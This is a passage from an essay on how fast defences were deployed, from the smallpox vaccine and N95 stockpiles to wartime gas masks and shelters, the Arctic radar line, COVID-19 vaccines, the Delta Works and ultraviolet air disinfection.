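The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In 2001 the government had 15.4 million doses of old vaccine, enough for about 5 percent of the population. After the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, officials began to worry that terrorists might release the virus.

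The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine from Acambis, a British company, in September 2000, for delivery by 2004. BioWorld, a trade publication, valued the deal at $343 million over 20 years. In the autumn of 2001 the CDC raised the order to 54 million doses and moved delivery up to late 2002.

That October, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson said that the government would buy a dose for every American. He first planned to order 300 million doses, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Awards $428M Smallpox Vaccine Contract To Acambis-Baxter Joint Venture*. The contract he announced on 28 November was for 155 million, which Acambis and its partner Baxter were to deliver by the end of 2002 for $428 million, or $2.76 a dose. The government could order fewer because early trials suggested that the old vaccine was just as effective when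 diluted to a fifth of its strength.

| Source of vaccine | Doses (millions) |
|---|---|
| Old vaccine, diluted fivefold | 77 |
| Contract of September 2000, as enlarged | 54 |
| Contract of November 2001 | 155 |
| Planned total by the end of 2002 | 286 |

On paper, coverage would rise from 5 to 100 percent in about 13 months, whereas the median technology in Greene and colleagues' data took 27.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. One buyer with emergency money made the decision, and nobody had to install anything. The new vaccine, like the old one, used vaccinia, a related virus that produces immunity to smallpox, so the makers didn't have to discover how to protect people. Baxter already had a plant in Europe to make it in bulk.

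The programme took longer than planned. BioWorld reported that in 2003 Acambis was still running final-stage trials, and its chief executive was waiting for the US contract to be "fulfilled" and the vaccine approved. American regulators licensed the vaccine from the larger contract in 2007. The government had ordered the vaccine before it was authorised, as Jersey City's water company had done with chlorine. A buyer can accept that risk more easily for a stockpile than for immediate use, because nobody receives the product unless there is an outbreak.

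The CDC did not want to vaccinate everyone in advance because it judged that serious complications from the vaccine were a bigger risk than an outbreak. A stockpile avoids that harm but leaves people without immunity until they are vaccinated, so the 286 million stockpiled doses would have protected Americans only if health workers could have found cases and vaccinated their contacts quickly enough.

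The government then had to pay for the factory as well as the vaccine. In 2008 the CDC gave Acambis a ten-year, $425 million contract to maintain production in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Acambis gets $425M CDC contract, proposes offering* (2008). Acambis had to deliver at least 9 million doses a year from the third year, or at least 72 million in all. At that minimum, each dose cost about $5.90, more than twice the 2001 price. Some of the difference is inflation, but the government was probably also paying to keep the production line ready. The contract let it raise its order to 39 million doses a year from the fifth year.

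### The respirators that nobody replaced

An N95 respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters out at least 95 percent of fine airborne particles. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reported that the American stockpile gave out 85 million N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Congress had paid for the stockpile's protective gear with emergency money in 2007 and 2009. After the pandemic, a federally backed task force and the manufacturers' trade association advised the government to replace about 100 million masks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. Although the manufacturers stood to gain from such an order, they were right that the masks were needed.

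Replacing them would not have cost much. If a respirator cost one dollar and lasted five years, a reserve of 100 million would have cost $20 million a year, or about 3 percent of the stockpile's annual budget of roughly $600 million. Yet GAO found no purchases of protective equipment over $1 million for the stockpile between 2015 and 2019. Most of the protective equipment it held in 2019 dated from the 2009 pandemic.

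Several things kept the stockpile's managers from buying respirators. The budget stayed fairly flat after 2002 while Congress and HHS kept adding responsibilities. Each time another agency developed a drug for a rare threat and bought the first supply, the managers took on the cost of storing and later replacing it. The CDC ran the stockpile until 2018, and officials there felt they could not ask for more stockpile money without cutting other CDC programmes. Then HHS moved the stockpile to a different office and reorganised the expert group that reviewed its contents. The group did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so managers kept basing purchases on a review of the 2016 stock.

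In August 2019, federal and state officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They concluded that the world's factories could not make enough protective equipment and that other countries would keep what they made. HHS sent out its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month the first American COVID-19 cases appeared.

In March 2020, The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* reported an estimate that the US would need 3.5 billion N95 respirators, or 9.6 million a day if spread over a year. The federal stockpile had started with 12.6 million, about 31 hours' supply at that rate. By 9 April it was almost out of respirators, surgical masks and gowns (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). Most hospitals kept little in reserve because they relied on suppliers to deliver goods as needed. Some bought protective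 equipment from paint shops and beauty salons, and states bid against one another and the federal government.

### Eleven months to refill

| Date | N95 respirators in the US stockpile (millions) |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | 12.6 |
| October 2020 | 107 |
| February 2021 | 307 |
| February 2022 | 626 |

According to GAO, the government set a goal during the pandemic of stockpiling 300 million N95s, meant to last 90 days, and reached it about eleven months after emptying its warehouses. By 1 September 2020 federal agencies had also supplied states and others with 92.4 million N95s, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. That was less than ten days' supply at the rate of 3.5 billion a year.

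Factories took a similar time to expand. 3M, the largest American respirator maker, needed most of 2020 to raise its monthly US output about fourfold. That is very fast compared with the other rollouts covered so far, but the first wave of infections had passed long before. The delay mattered more because a respirator can't help someone who has already caught the virus.

The number of respirators that would have been enough depends on the assumed rate of use. If 300 million is a 90-day supply, people would use 3.3 million a day, or 1.2 billion a year, about a third of the 3.5 billion estimate. At the rate in that estimate, 300 million would last 31 days. The two figures may cover different groups of users, since the federal stockpile only supplements what states and hospitals buy. Even so, a reserve that met its official target could run out in a month, well before factories had expanded.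 Fewer respirators would be needed if they were reusable, because one can last a worker through many shifts.

### Keeping factories alive between emergencies

From 2021, demand fell, hospitals returned to cheaper imports, and many of the newer American mask makers cut production, laid off workers or closed. Official reports on the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had both stressed the need for domestic factories that could meet demand in an emergency, but the government had not learned much from them.

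Europe has had the same problem with firefighting aircraft, another part of rescEU. No maker had a suitable new medium-sized amphibious plane for sale, so six countries asked a manufacturer outside the EU to restart production of a discontinued model. This required a minimum order of 20 planes, and negotiations took more than two years. One country signed its contract in 2024 and expects its aircraft in 2029 and 2030, more than a decade after the EU set up the reserve.

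Steady purchases could keep a smaller respirator producer in business, whereas a single large purchase gives factories a rush of work and then none until the whole reserve expires at once. Replacing a reserve of 300 million respirators every five years would take 60 million a year, or 5 million a month. That is only a small part of what 3M's American plants were making at the end of 2020, so a government that wants surge production also has to pay for idle capacity, as the CDC did with smallpox vaccine.

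### Finland's reserve

Finland was better prepared in 2020. It has kept emergency reserves of goods such as grain, fuel and medical supplies since the Cold War. A levy on fuel and electricity helps pay for them, so they don't have to compete with other health programmes for money every year, as the American stockpile did at the CDC. In March 2020 Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency began sending stored masks, some of them years old, to hospitals while other European countries were searching for supplies.

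The reserve gave Finland an advantage over its neighbours for several weeks, which is valuable when hospitals are filling up, but it could not supply a long pandemic. By April the agency was buying masks from China, and Finland depended on the same factories as everyone else. One shipment turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and the agency's head resigned over the purchases.

### Stockpiles in 2025 and 2026

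The United States has a much larger stock than before the pandemic, but its present size is hard to judge. HHS considers some of the quantities sensitive, and GAO left them out of its public report. The stockpile had 626 million N95s in February 2022, twice the goal, but the government had begun giving 400 million to the public that January. If N95s last five years, any left from 2020 and 2021 are expiring about now. GAO found that the stockpile had most of the recommended types of drugs and supplies but often too little of them, and that officials had never estimated the full cost of closing the gaps. In July 2025, HHS issued guidance on its agencies' roles when states need supplies, as GAO had recommended.

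The EU has bought a lot quickly but has not settled who will pay to maintain it. By July 2025 the Commission had spent €1.65 billion on 22 stockpiles of medical goods and equipment against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Most of rescEU's money came from the EU's temporary pandemic recovery fund. The Commission had to commit this money in grants to countries by the end of 2023, and the projects had to finish by September 2026. These deadlines affected what countries bought. When applicants for one round of funding asked for much less than was available, the Commission suggested that they ask for more, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and one raised its budget by 113 percent.

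The auditors found that nearly all the recovery-fund projects they examined were not fully stocked until early 2026, months before the money was due to end. In December 2025 the Commission allowed projects to continue until the end of 2028. As of March 2026 it still had not found the money to maintain the stocks until 2028, when the next EU budget begins. JA STOCKPILE's *Newsletter No. 1* (2026) describes a three-year project in which 54 partners in 25 countries are trying to learn from one another and improve how countries plan and manage medical reserves.

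A health department witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) that the United Kingdom entered the pandemic with a stockpile for influenza and just-in-time contracts to add to it. The planners had expected family doctors to buy their own protective equipment. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported from the inquiry's findings that the stockpile ran down much sooner than planned when the government began supplying them too. The government then had to buy at emergency prices. It wasted almost £10 billion of the roughly £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment, according to the inquiry's figures in *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE* (Krol, 2026). The wasted money would have paid for the hypothetical reserve of 100 million respirators for more than thirty years. A reserve would not have replaced all the emergency buying, but it would have given officials time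 to check what they were buying.

In March 2026 the British government promised to keep replenishing its protective equipment in a variety of products and sizes (Department of Health and Social Care, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*). In August it published a policy paper, *Stockpiles of medical products held by DHSC* (2026). Official minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, from a meeting before a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, record that stocks of protective equipment were below target in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland was above target for all 12 types of product, but its government was about to reconsider the targets.

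## Emergency programmes: gas masks, shelters, radar lines and pandemic vaccines

A government with no reserve has to make a defence and hand it out once the danger is in sight. The fastest such programmes took between 11 and 32 months, and in each of them somebody had finished part of the work before that period began. The Dutch sea defences in the last row of the table were built after a disaster but in peacetime, and they took 44 years.

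| Programme | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British civilian gas masks | Factory opens, January 1937 | About 38 million sent out, September 1938 | 20 months |
| British garden shelters | Announcement, December 1938 | 2.2 million delivered, April 1940 | 16 months |
| Distant Early Warning radar line | Main contract, December 1954 | In operation, August 1957 | 32 months |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Genetic sequence released, January 2020 | First dose after a full trial, December 2020 | 11 months |
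| Dutch Delta Works | Flood, February 1953 | Last storm barrier, May 1997 | 44 years |

### Forty million gas masks

In the 1930s many Britons expected the next war to begin with aircraft dropping poison gas on cities. British military scientists tested Belgian, Italian, Russian and French masks between 1930 and 1935, according to The National Archives' *Development of civilian gas masks*. In April 1936 officials were settling the final design of a simple civilian mask, which the government planned to give free to everyone in threatened areas, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1936).

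The factory opened nine months later, on 12 January 1937, according to the Auckland Star's *Gas Masks for All* (1937). Officials had saved time by converting a cotton mill in Blackburn, Lancashire, that had stood idle for three years. Papers Past's *England Preparing Against Air Raids* reports that about 360 workers, mostly weavers who had been unemployed, assembled masks from parts made by other firms around the country. They were making 150,000 a week that winter and were soon to reach 500,000.

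Gas mask production had reached 9 million by 19 June 1937 (Hansard, 1937) and about 40 million by 5 October 1938 (Hansard, 1938). By that November the masks had cost about £5 million (Hansard, *Air raid precautions*, 1938), or roughly two shillings and sixpence each. A single buyer ordered one design in three sizes, so the factory could repeat the same few steps for eighty weeks.

Ministers kept the masks in depots because they thought rubber and filters would spoil in people's homes. The depots stored them unassembled, but a test in June 1938 suggested that this would cause little delay, since 29 people could put together 30,000 masks in eight hours, or one per person every 28 seconds (Hansard, 1938). At that speed, about 37,000 people could assemble 38 million masks in one working day, and some 400,000 had already volunteered for air-raid work by then (Hansard, *Air raid precautionary services*).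 In April the Evening Post's *Gas-Mask Production* (1938) had reported a Home Office plan to give everyone a mask within eight hours.

The plan needed local councils to store the masks and measure their residents beforehand. The Home Office wrote to them on 4 April and again on 6 July, but hardly any acted. On 24 September, with Hitler threatening to invade Czechoslovakia, the Home Office told councils to start distributing the masks (Fridlund, *Keep Calm and Carry One*). The next day became known as "Gas Mask Sunday" (Grayzel, *The Age of the Gas Mask*), and people queued across the country for a fitting.

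Samuel Hoare, the Home Secretary, told MPs in November that his department had distributed more than 38 million masks within a few days. He also gave a figure of 30 million in the same speech (Hansard, *Air raid defence*), and Fridlund gives 35 million. The highest number may count masks that left the depots, and the lower ones masks that reached people. Britain had about 47 million inhabitants, so coverage after the first rush was between 63 and 80 percent.

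Herbert Morrison, who led the London County Council, said that some masks had arrived without vital parts, many had no cartons, and nine of the council's mental hospitals had received none. Hoare blamed the councils for ignoring his letters. Morrison argued that Parliament had given councils no legal duty before January 1938, and that the earlier letters had not settled who would pay. Both had a point, but Coventry sent in its residents' sizes under the same law and later reported that its needs had been met in every detail. The Home Office had already done the expensive part, manufacturing the masks, and most of the trouble came from a cheap clerical task that councils had left undone.

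### What the masks could do

Official tests found that the mask protected the face, eyes and lungs against every gas an enemy was known to have, according to Hansard (1937). It left the rest of the body exposed to mustard gas, which also blisters skin. The mask's designers meant it mainly for people caught outdoors, who would wear it until they reached a room sealed against gas. Hoare admitted in June 1938 that the gas precautions were chiefly meant to prevent panic.

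The 40 million masks of 1938 were an incomplete defence even in theory. Babies needed a different device, and officials were still sending out helmets for them in late September 1939, three weeks into the war (Hansard, 1939). In 1940 the authorities added an extra filter to the masks (Ruddy, *Collecting Home Front Gas Masks*).

Fridlund found that about three in four Londoners carried a mask at the outbreak of war. By the spring of 1940 few did, and after June 1941 the share fell to about 10 percent. A surprise attack would have caught most people without a mask, though they may have had one at home. Germany never dropped gas on Britain. The masks might have helped to deter it by making an attack less rewarding, but fear of retaliation might also have done so, and nobody can separate the two effects. Winston Churchill threatened retaliation in May 1942 if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union.

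Making gas masks also harmed workers. Some women who made them before and during the war later developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, according to *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales*.

### Garden shelters

High explosive was the greater danger, and Britain was much less prepared for it. During the Munich crisis, workers dug trenches for about 1 million people nationwide. The Home Office had preferred to keep people dispersed in their own houses, and its surveys of possible shelters were unfinished.

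After the crisis the government put a new minister, Sir John Anderson, in charge. Engineers reported to him on 20 December 1938, and deliveries of steel shelters began on 20 February 1939 (Hansard, 1939). The wider scheme cost £20 million, most of it for these shelters (Papers Past's *Air-Raid Protection*), and covered nearly 20 million people. Anderson warned that the scheme could not give complete protection, and The Palestine Post's *Millions to Be Spent on British A.R.P* (1938) noted that nobody would be safe from a direct hit.

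The Anderson shelter was a small corrugated-steel hut for up to six people, which householders sank into the garden and covered with earth. The government gave it free to poorer families. Officials could go from report to first delivery in two months because factories already made corrugated steel in bulk and householders did most of the installation.

| Date | Shelters supplied | Average per week since the previous row |
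|---|---|---|
| 30 April 1939 | 357,000 | 36,000 |
| 31 May 1939 | 571,545 | 48,000 |
| 27 September 1939 | 1,303,400 | 43,000 |
| 18 April 1940 | 2,236,000 | 32,000 |

The totals for April, May and September come from ministers' answers in three issues of Hansard (1939), and the last total comes from an answer in Hansard (1940). They rose in nearly a straight line rather than an S-curve, because millions of people wanted a shelter from the first day and the pace depended on how much galvanised sheet the steel mills could produce.

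The government tried to ease that bottleneck by importing steel bars from Australia and the Continent. In June 1939 Anderson told MPs that he was raising the order to 2.5 million shelters (Hansard (1939)). When war came, other users needed the same steel sheet, including factories that had to black out their windows (Hansard (1939)). In April 1940 the government stopped at about 90 percent of the order and gave the remaining steel to the armed forces. It offered the last councils brick and concrete designs instead. Production must have resumed later, since the RAF Museum's *Air Raid Shelter Protection* puts the final total at 3.6 million.

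The museum also says that 1.5 million shelters had been distributed before the war began, but ministers' figures were still below that in late September 1939. If distribution was steady between the May and September totals, about 1.16 million were in place on 3 September, roughly half of the 2.25 million that officials first thought necessary. By the time the heavy bombing of London began in September 1940, the shelters could hold about 11.5 million people, mostly because Germany had not attacked the city heavily in the first year of the war.

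People in flats had no garden for a shelter, and families with gardens found the shelters damp. The next design was a steel table with mesh sides that a family could sleep under indoors. It took its name from Herbert Morrison, who was by then Home Secretary. The catalogue entry for *The design and testing of the table (Morrison) indoor shelter* (1941) describes how engineers tested it by pulling down bomb-damaged houses on top of it.

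The Morrison shelter worked well but arrived late. *Morrison shelters* reports that 120 of 136 people who used one in severely damaged houses escaped serious injury. The deaths came from a direct hit, and some of the injured had put the shelter in the wrong place. In February 1941, Morrison told MPs that production had not started and might do so around the end of March (Hansard (1941)). One MP later complained that councils had received some parts a month before the others (Hansard). Half a million shelters were in use at the end of 1941, seven months after the heaviest bombing had ended. The Anderson shelter was cruder, but engineers had designed it before the war, so it was available when the bombs fell.

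### A radar line across the Arctic

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and its bombers could reach North America by flying over the Arctic. In the summer of 1952, a group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a chain of radar stations in the far north to detect the bombers. President Truman approved the goal at the end of that year. The resulting Distant Early Warning line ran about 3,000 miles from Alaska across Canada.

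Engineers built trial stations in Alaska in 1953, and Western Electric, a telephone equipment maker, took the main contract in December 1954. Canada formally consented only in May 1955. Ships could reach most of the coast for just a few weeks each summer, so the builders had to land a year's heavy supplies in that time, and aircraft carried much of the rest. About 25,000 people worked on the project in some capacity, and it cost several hundred million dollars at the prices of the time. Crews built a few standard types of station from prefabricated modules.

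The radar line began operating on 13 August 1957. Eight days later the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile over its full range for the first time, and in October the same kind of rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The new radars were designed to detect aircraft, but a missile would pass hundreds of miles above them and land about half an hour after launch.

The Soviet Union put its first few missiles on duty around the start of 1960, seven years after Truman's approval. The line had taken 4.6 of those years to build, so

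years at full value = years until the threat changes − rollout time = 7 − 4.6 = 2.4

A further delay of two and a half years would have used up the whole period in which bombers were the main danger. Unlike a mask or shelter, which protects its owner as soon as it arrives, a part-built line would have been of little use, because bombers could have flown through the gap.

In 1958 the United States began building a different radar at Thule, Greenland, that could detect missiles, and it was operating by about 1960. The United States closed Icy Cape and other small stations of the old line in 1963. The main stations stayed open longer because the Soviet Union kept its bombers, and the last ones closed in 1993. The old line still had some value, since those bombers would otherwise have had an open route over the Arctic, but the United States had paid for a complete defence against bombers when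 the Soviet Union was already shifting to missiles.

### COVID-19 vaccines: what came before the eleven months

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. The British regulator authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and the German firm BioNTech on 2 December, 327 days later, and nurses gave the first doses on 8 December. The mumps vaccine, often named as the previous fastest, had taken about four years in the 1960s. Russia and China approved vaccines for some uses earlier in 2020, before the large trials had finished.

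Most of the proof predated the pandemic. The Pfizer vaccine contains messenger RNA, which the body's cells use as instructions for making the virus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that changing one of the chemical letters in RNA stops the body from reacting violently to it. Other researchers developed tiny droplets of fat to carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first drug to use them.

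Vaccine designers also drew on earlier research into MERS, a related coronavirus. The spike changes shape when it enters a cell, and antibodies against the later shape protect poorly. In 2017 researchers reported that replacing two of the MERS spike's amino acids held it in its earlier shape. Designers could make the same change to the new virus's spike within days. The American firm Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March 2020, 66 days after the sequence appeared. Oxford University researchers, who developed another vaccine, had already tested their method in people against MERS.

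Trials then ran into one another. Pfizer and BioNTech started with small groups, and their large trial began in late July while they were still collecting earlier results. About 44,000 people took part, half of whom received a dummy injection. A trial like this ends when enough participants have fallen ill. It had counted 170 cases by November, 8 of them in the vaccine group and 162 in the other:

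efficacy = 1 − 8/162 = 95 percent

The virus was spreading so widely that the trial recorded the cases it needed in under four months. For a rare disease, the same trial could have taken years, and more money would not have helped much. Regulators also reviewed the data as it arrived, instead of waiting for a complete file as they normally would.

### Paying before the proof

The largest saving came from making the vaccine before anyone knew that it worked. The trials were no smaller for it, and the extra risk fell on whoever paid for the factories. Whether this is worth doing depends on three numbers. Let C be the cost of the early manufacture, p the chance that the product works, m the number of months saved and B the benefit of each month. If the product works, the buyer would have spent C anyway and gains mB. If it fails, the buyer loses C. The gamble breaks even when

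p × m × B = (1 − p) × C, or p = C/(C + m × B)

Suppose that early manufacture costs $1 billion and saves six months, and that each month is worth $10 billion. These figures are invented, though losses in 2020 were if anything larger. Then p is 1/61, so the purchase is worth making if the vaccine has more than a 1.6 percent chance of working. The same calculation is much less favourable for a defence against an attack that may never happen, because B has to be multiplied by the chance of the attack.

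The United States launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and spread more than $10 billion over six vaccines. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 percent. All six targeted the spike protein, so their chances were linked and the spread reduced the risk of total failure by less than this calculation implies. The government also took less financial risk with Pfizer than with Moderna. Moderna received public money for its trials as well as an order for doses, whereas Pfizer paid for its own trials and signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if its vaccine was authorised.

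Some vaccine investments failed. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine in December 2020 after it produced a weak response in older people. In 2021, the vaccine from CureVac, a German firm part-owned by the German state, prevented fewer than half of cases.

### The climb to world coverage

By the end of 2021 nearly 60 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, but in low-income countries the share was below 10 percent. Coverage levelled off at around 70 percent worldwide and roughly a third in low-income countries. World coverage rose from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, the measure Greene and colleagues use, in less than a year, faster than any technology in the table of American examples.

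Rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine output. COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because India restricted exports that spring during its own epidemic. Advance purchases led companies to build more capacity, which eventually helped everyone, but they also determined which countries got vaccines first. Pfizer's vaccine also had to be stored at about −70°C, and many hospitals had no freezers that cold.

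Protection also wore off faster than coverage grew. The Omicron variant, which spread from November 2021, infected many vaccinated people, though the vaccines still prevented most severe illness. Health services had to offer further doses to people already counted as vaccinated.

### The Delta Works

On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Johan van Veen, a government engineer, had warned for years that the dikes were too low and had studied ways to close off the estuaries. The government appointed an expert committee within three weeks. Repair crews closed the last breach that November, so restoring the old level of protection took nine months.

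The committee went much further, proposing dams across the mouths of the estuaries that would shorten the coastline by some 700 kilometres. For the most populous area, it set a standard of no more than one flood in 10,000 years. Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and the first storm barrier, on a river near Rotterdam, went into service the same year. The plan allowed about 25 years for the work. Engineers started with the smaller channels to gain experience for the large ones, and had closed most of the estuaries by the early 1970s.

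Public priorities then changed, and fishermen and conservationists objected that a solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt would destroy the tidal bay and its oysters, mussels and birds. In the mid-1970s the government switched to a barrier with 62 steel gates that close only in storms. Engineers had to design special ships to place its piers, and it opened in 1986. Rotterdam's shipping channel got a barrier in 1997, after the government decided against raising the dikes through old towns.

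Like the British mask programme, the Dutch programme had a single buyer, ample public money and a body of earlier research. But it could not mass-produce one design, because each channel needed its own structure. The same few specialists moved from one structure to the next, so the work went largely in sequence. Doubling the budget would have sped up the work less than in a mask factory, where a second assembly line doubles output.

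Waiting was also less dangerous for the Dutch. If a storm as bad as that of 1953 comes once in 300 years, the chance of another in the 33 years before the Eastern Scheldt barrier opened was 1 − (299/300)^33, or about 10 percent. That is a serious risk, but each finished dam reduced it for the land behind, and delay did not make the sea more dangerous. The government could therefore take ten extra years to save the bay. The builders of the Arctic radar line could not have waited that long, because the Soviet Union was working on its missiles at the same time.

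## Defences against airborne disease being built today

Researchers produced a COVID-19 vaccine in eleven months because others had spent years on the parts they needed. Charities, companies and a few governments are now paying for similar early work on physical defences against the next airborne pandemic, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They favour defences that work on any airborne germ. A lamp or a mask can protect people on the first day of an outbreak, while vaccine makers must wait until scientists identify the virus.

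Manufacturers already sell most of the equipment. The main gaps are evidence that it prevents infections in ordinary buildings, and money to install it.

| Defence | Where it stands in late 2026 | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| Portable air filters | On general sale; installation and upkeep remain | $100–500 |
| Upper-room ultraviolet lamps | On sale for decades, with good evidence against tuberculosis, but rare outside health care | Often over $1,000 |
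| Far-ultraviolet lamps | On sale while researchers still work on the proof | $500–2,500 |
| Disinfecting vapours | Proof | No established market |
| Reusable respirators | In mass production for industry, with few in pandemic reserves | $20–50 |
| Sequencing of wastewater | Running at a limited number of sites | Mostly laboratory costs |

### Cleaning the air in a room

An air filter uses a fan to push air through a mat of fine fibres. HEPA filters, the best common grade, catch 99.97 percent of the virus particles that reach them, according to the University of Melbourne's *Guide to air cleaners* (2026). The guide recommends at least six air changes an hour, where one air change is a volume of clean air equal to that of the room, but says existing buildings have trouble reaching this. Anyone can plug in a portable filter on the day it arrives, but it is noisy at full power, and a teacher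 who turns the fan down to be heard loses much of the benefit.

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of germs so that they can't multiply. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) lists it alongside filtration as a way to clean air. Traditional lamps, which emit light at 254 nanometres, also burn eyes and skin, so installers mount them above head height and shine the light across the top of the room. Air currents carry germs up into the beam and bring cleaner air back down. CHAIR, a Canadian coalition against hospital infections, reports in its press release *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) that a Winnipeg hospital and British Columbia's provincial health authority have signed letters of intent to test fan-assisted lamps of this kind. The lamps removed up to 99.7 percent of airborne germs in tests at the University of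 Leeds. The pilots should show whether patients also catch fewer viruses.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, shorter than that of the light from upper-room lamps. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb nearly all of it, but it passes easily into something as small as a virus. A far-UVC lamp can therefore shine on people and treat the air between them as they talk, which filters and upper-room lamps do badly.

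In 2022, researchers tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber. They cut the concentration of airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent while staying within exposure limits, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. This article from March 2025 puts the effect at 184 air changes an hour, and gives the CDC's recommendation for workplaces as five. The two results are the same measurement in different units. If ordinary ventilation supplies V air changes an hour and a lamp adds the equivalent of L, the lamp cuts the concentration of germs by

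e = L/(V + L)

The chamber had three air changes an hour, and 184/187 is 98.4 percent.

An ordinary room with one lamp does less well. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* replies to an analysis by Binder, which found filters cheaper at current prices but assumed a $2,500 lamp. The reply uses the $500 Aerolamp, which gave a median of 11.6 equivalent air changes an hour in a simulated room of 30 square metres. The lamp's output falls steadily to 70 percent over 11,000 hours, so the average is 85 percent of the starting value, or 9.9 air changes. With three air changes from ventilation, e is 9.9/12.9, or 77 percent. At $500, a lamp is a reasonable alternative to a good filter, and it makes no noise.

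Covering a whole country would still be expensive. American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor. One lamp for every 30 square metres would mean 300 million lamps, or $150 billion at $500 each, and 11,000 hours is only about five years of office use. Equipping the most crowded third would take 100 million lamps. Making those in five years would require about 385,000 a week, somewhat below the 500,000 gas masks a week planned at the Blackburn factory, though gas masks are much simpler. Lamp makers have some related experience, and Excimerlight, for example, also makes ultraviolet systems for semiconductor factories.

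Disinfecting vapours are at an earlier stage. They are usually made from glycols, the syrupy liquids that theatres use to make fog. A machine evaporates a small amount of glycol, which condenses on floating droplets and inactivates the germs inside. Scientists at the University of Chicago studied the method in the early 1940s, and in January 2021 American regulators gave Georgia and Tennessee temporary permission to use one glycol product in some indoor spaces. A building could start using vapour within hours, without an electrician, so it may suit an emergency even if few people would agree to breathe it all year.

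### Masks that last and early warning

A reusable respirator, already worn by painters and asbestos workers, has a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. A worker who used one disposable respirator per shift would get through about 250 in a year, while a reusable one lasts for years if its owner cleans it and changes the filters. At $30 each, a government could buy one for each of 50 million workers whose jobs can't stop in a pandemic for $1.5 billion. If they lasted ten years, replacing them would cost $150 million a year, a quarter of the American stockpile's annual budget before the pandemic.

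Hospitals mostly prefer disposable masks because reusable ones muffle speech and staff have to disinfect them. Many reusable models also have a valve that lets out unfiltered breath, so they protect the wearer but not the patient. Governments have mainly stockpiled disposables too. The obstacle to wider use is therefore low demand, and the factories that sell reusable masks to industry would have to expand quickly if demand rose suddenly.

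Wastewater sequencing could give people more time to put on masks and switch on filters, though it doesn't block infection itself. Infected people shed viruses into sewers, and public health laboratories already test sewage at more than a thousand American sites, mostly for specific known viruses. In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the water, and software looks for sequences that are new, increasing or suspicious. This is difficult because almost everything in sewage is harmless. If one fragment in 100 million came from a new virus, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would find about ten.

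The extra warning from sequencing depends on how fast the outbreak is growing. Detecting an outbreak when 0.1 percent of a city has been infected, instead of 1 percent, gains log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. If cases double every five days, that is about 17 days. Managers of the American stockpile took slightly less time to ship most of their supplies in 2020, so the extra warning would be valuable for distributing masks but almost useless for a defence that needs new ducts.

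### The school trials of the 1930s and 1940s

Doctors and engineers have tried putting ultraviolet lamps in ordinary buildings before. In the 1930s William Wells, an American engineer, argued that people catch some diseases from tiny droplets that float in the air for hours, and showed in the laboratory that ultraviolet light killed germs in such droplets. From 1937, his team fitted upper-room lamps in classrooms in and around Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of the susceptible children in rooms with lamps caught measles at school, compared with about 54 percent in rooms without. The lamps were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

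Later trials were disappointing. In 1945–46, researchers put lamps in large rural schools in New York State. Measles seems to have spread more slowly there, but many children still caught it, and many of them rode to school together on buses without lamps. A trial in Southall, near London, in the late 1940s found little effect on children's total illness. Those children also had plenty of chances to infect one another outside class.

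By then doctors had other ways of fighting infection. According to Asimov Press, American deaths from tuberculosis fell by half between 1940 and 1950, and a measles vaccine followed in 1963. Most health officials also believed that respiratory diseases spread mainly through close contact and large droplets that fall within a metre or two. If so, cleaning a whole room's air would achieve little. Hospitals and schools lost interest in the lamps, which needed regular cleaning and new bulbs.

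The evidence that the lamps worked nevertheless improved. In Baltimore in the late 1950s, Richard Riley, a physician who had worked with Wells, piped air from a tuberculosis ward to cages of guinea pigs. Animals that breathed untreated air kept catching the disease, while none of those that breathed irradiated air did. In a similar experiment in Lima in the 2000s, 35 percent of the guinea pigs breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5 percent when upper-room lamps were on in the ward, a reduction of 73 percent. By then, some American hospitals and homeless shelters had installed lamps again, after tuberculosis returned to cities in the late 1980s.

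The lamps in New York's classrooms probably did what Wells expected. They just covered too little of the children's day.

### How much coverage is enough

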